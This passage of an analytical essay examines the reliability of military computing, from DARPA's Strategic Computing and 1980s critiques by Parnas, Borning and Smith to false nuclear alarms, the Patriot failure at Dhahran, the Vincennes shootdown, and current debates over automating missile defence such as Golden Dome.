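Thomborson, Siegel and Markoff worried that military money would draw people away from civilian work, and DARPA recognised the same risk. It planned to recruit most of the programme's staff from industry, partly to avoid "a dangerous depletion of the university computer science community". This protected the universities by shifting the burden onto companies, which Siegel and Markoff wrote about. DARPA argued that companies had so many engineers that they would hardly notice the loss.

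Much of the money paid for things that civilians could use. DARPA estimated that by the autumn of 1988 the programme had helped 120 people earn master's degrees and 100 earn doctorates. It supported MOSIS, a service that let university researchers order chips they had designed. It also paid for the development of the Connection Machine, a computer with about 65,000 simple processors working at once. By 1988 its second model could sustain between 2 and 10 billion calculations a second on large problems. The machines were hard to program, and their maker later stopped building hardware, but they showed that massively parallel computing could work. Roland and Shiman count them as perhaps the programme's most visible success.

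Military funding also distorted some of the research. Carnegie Mellon's researchers had to build the *Carl Vinson* system without seeing the information it would use, because the Navy's data was secret and they neither had nor wanted security clearances. DARPA also concentrated on expert systems and gave little attention to neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large sets of numbers to fit examples. That now looks like a serious mistake, though many civilian researchers made it as well. Military money later helped to correct it, as Schwartz began to fund work on neural networks and a later Pentagon programme paid for Navlab II, which used them and reached 62 miles an hour on a highway.

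Parnas had argued that military funding of software research was "inefficient and ineffective". The failed applications support the charge of inefficiency, but "ineffective" is too strong because the funding also trained researchers and produced new computers. Strategic Computing was too small to show how military contracts as a whole affected American industry. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, asks whether small increments of progress are worth billions of dollars. The answer depends on what the same researchers would have done with other funding.

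### From written rules to learning

The sceptics of the 1980s mostly criticised programs built from hand-written rules. Most artificial intelligence now learns from data, so it doesn't depend on experts stating their own rules correctly. Developers still work by trial and error, finding failures and adding examples to fix them. The programs are also harder to inspect, because what they have learned is spread across millions or billions of numbers. Nobody can list in advance all the cases where a program will fail, but developers can measure how often it fails if they can test it on enough cases like those it will meet.

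Driving is the best example of a task that computers came to do dependably. In 2004 DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best one got just over seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and the winner, from Stanford, had partly learned from data which ground was safe to drive on. The course was far longer than the distance DARPA had wanted its land vehicle to cover, but this success came 13 years after the last of DARPA's vision goals was due. By January 2025 the company Waymo had covered 56.7 million miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Its researchers calculated that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

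Self-driving cars still make strange mistakes. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an odd angle, because its software had misjudged where the truck would go. A few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same truck. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo corrected the software across its fleet. If an army's vehicles shared a flaw like this, it might lose many of them in battle before anyone could correct it.

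Parnas's forecast about automatic programming has held up less well. It was right for more than 30 years, but people can now describe a program in ordinary English and get working code. Google said in October 2024 that artificial intelligence generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed, and the share has grown since. But the code is not always reliable. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave 80 programming tasks to more than 100 models and found security flaws in 45% of the results, though current models are much stronger and that figure may be out of date. Parnas's narrower point about SDI still holds, because even if a model could write perfect code from a description, someone would still have to describe the enemy's decoys.

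### An enemy who adapts

Waymo's record comes from roads where almost nobody is trying to make the cars fail. When protesters in San Francisco did try in 2023, they found that they could stop a driverless car just by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet.

DARPA ran into the same problem with a robot meant to detect people. Paul Scharre tells the story in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days training the system on US Marines who walked around it, and then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

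An average success rate is a poor guide to performance in cases like these. Suppose a detector spots 999 out of every 1,000 people who walk past it but never spots anyone under a box. It will seem almost perfect in a town where hardly anyone wears a box, but it will miss every soldier who hides under one. More testing helps only if the testers think of using a box before the enemy does.

Military conditions can make these systems less accurate even when no enemy is trying to deceive them. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps uses Maven, which searches images for possible targets. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the corps's soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Maven can still be valuable because it searches far more images than people can, and people then check what it finds. NATO bought a version in 2025,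 but armed forces can want a system for its speed even when they have little reason to trust its results.

The strongest evidence against the sceptics comes from Ukraine. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot. Some drones now carry software that keeps following a target the pilot has picked, so they can finish the attack without the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance had raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. The critics of the 1980s would not have expected artificial intelligence to make a weapon more dependable against an enemy trying to stop it.

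However, these drones have a narrow job. A person chooses the target, and the software only has to follow it for the last part of the flight. As with regional missile defences, failures are survivable, and frequent use lets engineers correct the software.

If a weapon rarely fires, or its mistakes could kill many people, its users need grounds other than experience to trust it. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, warns that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be, and does not appear to be developing such tools.

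## False alarms, wrong specifications and human judgement

Systems that warn of nuclear attack are an extreme case of this problem. They run every day, but nobody has ever used them to detect a real one. Alan Borning wrote the chapter on these systems in *Computers in Battle*. The argument below comes from his February 1987 article on the same subject in *Communications of the ACM*, and the chapter may differ in places.

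Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, asked whether either superpower could responsibly adopt policies that assumed its warning computers would never fail. He argued that there was serious doubt whether anyone could make them reliable enough, and that this doubt justified caution, even without proof that they would fail, because a mistake could help start a nuclear war.

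### The alarm of 3 June 1980

At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers called the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning system from Colorado, but NORAD had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared and then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union. Next, a display at the Pentagon showed missiles launched from submarines.

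The duty controller in Nebraska ordered about 100 B-52 crews to start their engines so they could take off before any warheads arrived. Missile crews went to a higher state of alert, and a flying command post took off in Hawaii. Meanwhile, the top duty officers at the three sites conferred and doubted the warning, because NORAD's own screens showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were receiving different information. They cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds.

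NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the error would recur. It did three days later, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Engineers blamed a chip in a computer that passed warnings from NORAD to the other command posts. To test the links, this computer constantly sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, but with the number of missiles set to zero. When the chip failed, other digits replaced some of the zeros. Borning described these digits as random, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that they were 2s, so that 000 became 002 or 200.

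The design of the messages was a worse fault than the 46-cent chip because they had no error check. One of the simplest checks is a parity bit, which records whether a message contains an odd or even number of ones. Changing a 0 to a 2 in binary alters exactly one bit, so a parity bit would have exposed any message with a single false 2.

### Why Borning did not think war was close

Borning thought the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles. People had time to notice the computer was wrong, and NORAD's procedures required a second, independent kind of sensor to confirm an attack. Satellites could detect the heat of a launch almost at once, and radar could pick up the missiles about halfway through their 30-minute flight.

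The second sensor greatly reduces the risk of acting on a false alarm if its faults are independent of the first's. Suppose the satellites and the radars each produce three false alarms a year, each lasting five minutes. A country that fires on the satellites' warning alone would have a false reason to fire three times a year, but both systems would be wrong at the same moment only about once in 5,800 years.

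An earlier alarm, on 9 November 1979, is less comforting because the independent check worked with very little time left. Data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning displays, and ten fighters took off. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, an aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles and then rang back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive links this story to the November alarm.

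Borning could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had failed in the same way, but they had. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches after its sensors apparently mistook sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not alert his superiors, a decision that *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) calls risky. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But this alarm supports Borning's fears better than the American ones do, because so much depended on one man's judgement.

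### Crises and launch-on-warning

Borning worried most about alarms during a crisis. Officers who already expect an attack are less likely to blame an alarm on the computer, and each side may respond to the other's precautions by raising its own alert level. He borrowed an example from November 1956, when Britain and France were fighting Egypt and Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary. In one night, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet moving towards the Mediterranean. One general feared that the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a single massive nuclear attack. The jets were actually swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

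Nobody could safely test how the American and Soviet warning systems would behave together on high alert. Borning applied Parnas's point about realistic testing to the people in the command posts as well as their software.

Launch-on-warning would remove much of the time that had let people catch the error in 1980. It appealed because missiles had become accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos, so a country that waited might lose its own. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a limited version. If satellites detected a massive attack, the United States would launch about 50 missiles unarmed and arm them in flight by coded command. He calculated that the risk of random noise matching the code was negligible.

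Borning accepted the calculation but thought it missed most of the danger. The plan dropped the requirement for radar confirmation, and the Soviet Union would see 50 missiles coming without knowing that they were unarmed. He also noted that any country with such a policy would probably switch it on only in a crisis. The country would in effect be admitting that its warning system was not fully trustworthy, then relying on it when caution mattered most.

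Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, suggested instead that the country wait 24 hours after an attack before retaliating. Submarines would keep enough missiles safe. But the president's communications would also have to survive a day of nuclear war, and Borning's evidence of their weakness made that doubtful. Leaders who expect to lose contact with their forces have a reason to fire early, so more dependable communications could make an accidental war less likely.

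### The rising moon

On 5 October 1960 the warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. A radar at Thule, in Greenland, had detected the rising moon. Smith recounts in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that officers doubted the warning because the system was new, tensions were fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. An attempt to override the error failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea cable.

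Brian Cantwell Smith used this alarm to explain what program verification can and cannot do. Programmers begin with a simplified model of the world and use it to write both the specification and the program. A proof shows only that the program meets the specification, not that the model includes everything that matters. If the designers at Thule had left the moon out of their model, they could have proved the program correct and still received the false alarm.

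Smith gave the example of a program meant to split a number C into two factors. The specification says it must find A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification, but the user wanted 2 and 7. If the user then rules out 1, the program returns −1 and −14. Each failure is easy to fix once somebody has seen it, but nobody can list every such failure in advance for a program that must recognise a nuclear attack.

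Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call these results proofs of "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". He still thought the proofs were useful, since writing one forces people to state their assumptions.

### What proofs can cover now

Parnas raised five objections to relying on verification for SDI:

- The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and SDI would need millions.
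- Nobody had a trustworthy specification to prove the software against.
- Long proofs often contain errors, especially when only their author has read them.
- The most practical methods worked only for programs that did one thing at a time.
- No method could handle unknown damage to the hardware.

Researchers have since answered much of the objection about size. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. DARPA later used seL4 in an unmanned helicopter. Hired attackers who were given control of one part of the helicopter's software could not reach the flight controls. But SDI's software would have been more than a thousand times as long as seL4.

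Artificial intelligence is reducing the labour of proving that programs meet their specifications. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested general-purpose language models on thousands of small programming tasks, each with a formal specification. The models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but for only 27% in Lean, which usually requires more detailed proofs. Current models are much stronger, and by 2026 models were also writing long computer-checked proofs in research mathematics.

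Parnas's worry about unread proofs is also much less serious now, because a small, trusted program can check every step of a proof, though people still have to read the specification. Researchers have verified some programs that do several things at once, and some networks that keep working when a few computers crash. These proofs assume particular kinds of failure, and an enemy can cause other kinds.

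His objection about the specification still holds almost entirely, as it does for AI-written code. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a flaw that let programs steal secrets by measuring tiny differences in processor timing. Many earlier security proofs had left timing out of their models. Similar mistakes are also common in more ordinary military software. *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found poorly defined requirements and tests that used inaccurate models.

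### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery that was supposed to defend the area did not fire.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the battery's clock, which counted tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer converted this count to seconds, using registers that held only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the computer cut the number short. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.0000000954 seconds in every tenth. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

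- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second
- 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds = about 0.343 seconds

GAO calculated that this moved the area where the radar looked for the Scud by 687 metres. That implies a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second, faster than the 3,750 miles an hour (about 1,680 metres a second) that GAO gives for a Scud. At the lower speed the shift would be about 575 metres. Either shift would have made the system lose the Scud, because it lost its target once the shift reached 137 metres, after about 20 hours.

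A steady clock error should mostly cancel out when a computer subtracts one time from another. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that this one had not because programmers had installed a more accurate conversion in some parts of the software but not in others. Borning had cited an estimate that 20% to 50% of software fixes introduce a new error, and this fix appears to have done so.

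On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift after eight hours. It released a correction on 16 February, but assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for very long. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in about a minute. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

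This case fits Smith's argument. The designers had expected Patriot to fight aircraft in Europe, moving often and running for only a few hours at a time. A proof that the clock was accurate enough over those few hours would have been valid but useless at Dhahran. Trying to prove it accurate enough for any running time would have exposed the error. Verification could therefore have helped if someone had thought to ask for that proof, although even a working battery might have missed the Scud.

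### What the *Vincennes* showed its crew

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system in the world. Its crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter.

The Navy's history of the event, Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, shows how far the crew's conclusions differed from the data.

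| | What the ship's system had | What the crew concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Height | The aircraft was climbing | It was descending to attack |
| Identity | The airliner was sending a civilian code; a military code probably came from a fighter on the ground | Both codes came from the approaching aircraft |
| Track number | The airliner was now 4131; 4474 was an American jet far away | 4474 was still the approaching aircraft |

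The system contributed to the last mistake. It had first labelled the airliner 4474, then switched to the number that another ship was using for it and gave 4474 to the American jet. When the captain asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, the crew correctly told him that the jet was descending. After the investigation, the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, announced changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

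A sailor had also checked the flight schedule and missed the airliner's listing, partly because the flight was late and the room was dark. The captain of a less advanced ship nearby, the *Sides*, correctly decided that the aircraft was civilian, but he said nothing because he assumed *Vincennes* had better information.

Borning had predicted that people would judge warnings badly under stress, and the crew that shot down Flight 655 did so even though their sensors correctly showed the aircraft climbing. A program that blocked firing at climbing aircraft with civilian codes would have saved everyone on board, though an enemy could exploit such a rule. Keeping a person in charge is therefore a poor safeguard if that person has only a few minutes and a confusing display.

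### The case for leaving people out

Supporters of automation can point to *Vincennes* as an example of human error, and they argue that some attacks leave no time for human judgement. A defence that hits missiles while their engines are still burning may have only about 90 seconds. In a large attack, it would also have to assign hundreds of targets at once. Sherman (2025) reports in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* that Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that Golden Dome's battle management must be fully autonomous.

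Smith would have agreed that giving a person a few seconds to decide is no real protection. He thought such a decision should worry people whether a human or a machine made it, and he suggested treaties to slow the weapons down. But a treaty can't help against a country that refuses to sign it or breaks it.

Automation is much easier to justify for interceptors than for nuclear missiles. An interceptor fired at a false target may only be wasted, although it can also kill people, as happened with Flight 655. Borning added that the other side might mistake a defensive launch for an attack, or that the launch might set off further alerts.

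In 2024 the United States and China agreed that people, not artificial intelligence, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement doesn't cover interceptors or stop software from producing the warning on which a president acts. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

The armed forces are preparing to automate more of missile defence. Golden Dome's 2025 presentation to industry included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", according to Defense One (2025). Defense News reported in *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) that the Army planned to define what each operator does at each terminal and then work out which data automated systems would need.

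On 14 September 2026 General Guetlein said that Golden Dome could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more automated as the threat accelerated. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support the programme and accept that people can't approve every shot in a large attack. But they ask who will decide that the threat has accelerated, and which targets the system will then refuse to engage. They want officials to write these rules in advance and rehearse them, as Israel has done for its automatic missile warnings. Rehearsal is easier for Israel because it has thousands of real launches to learn from, and because a false siren does much less harm than a mistaken shot.

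General James Abrahamson, the director of SDI, had suggested something similar to Congress in the 1980s. He proposed putting important parts of the shield under automatic control only during a crisis, to reduce the risk of an accident in peacetime. Borning replied that a crisis was the worst time for the system to activate by accident.
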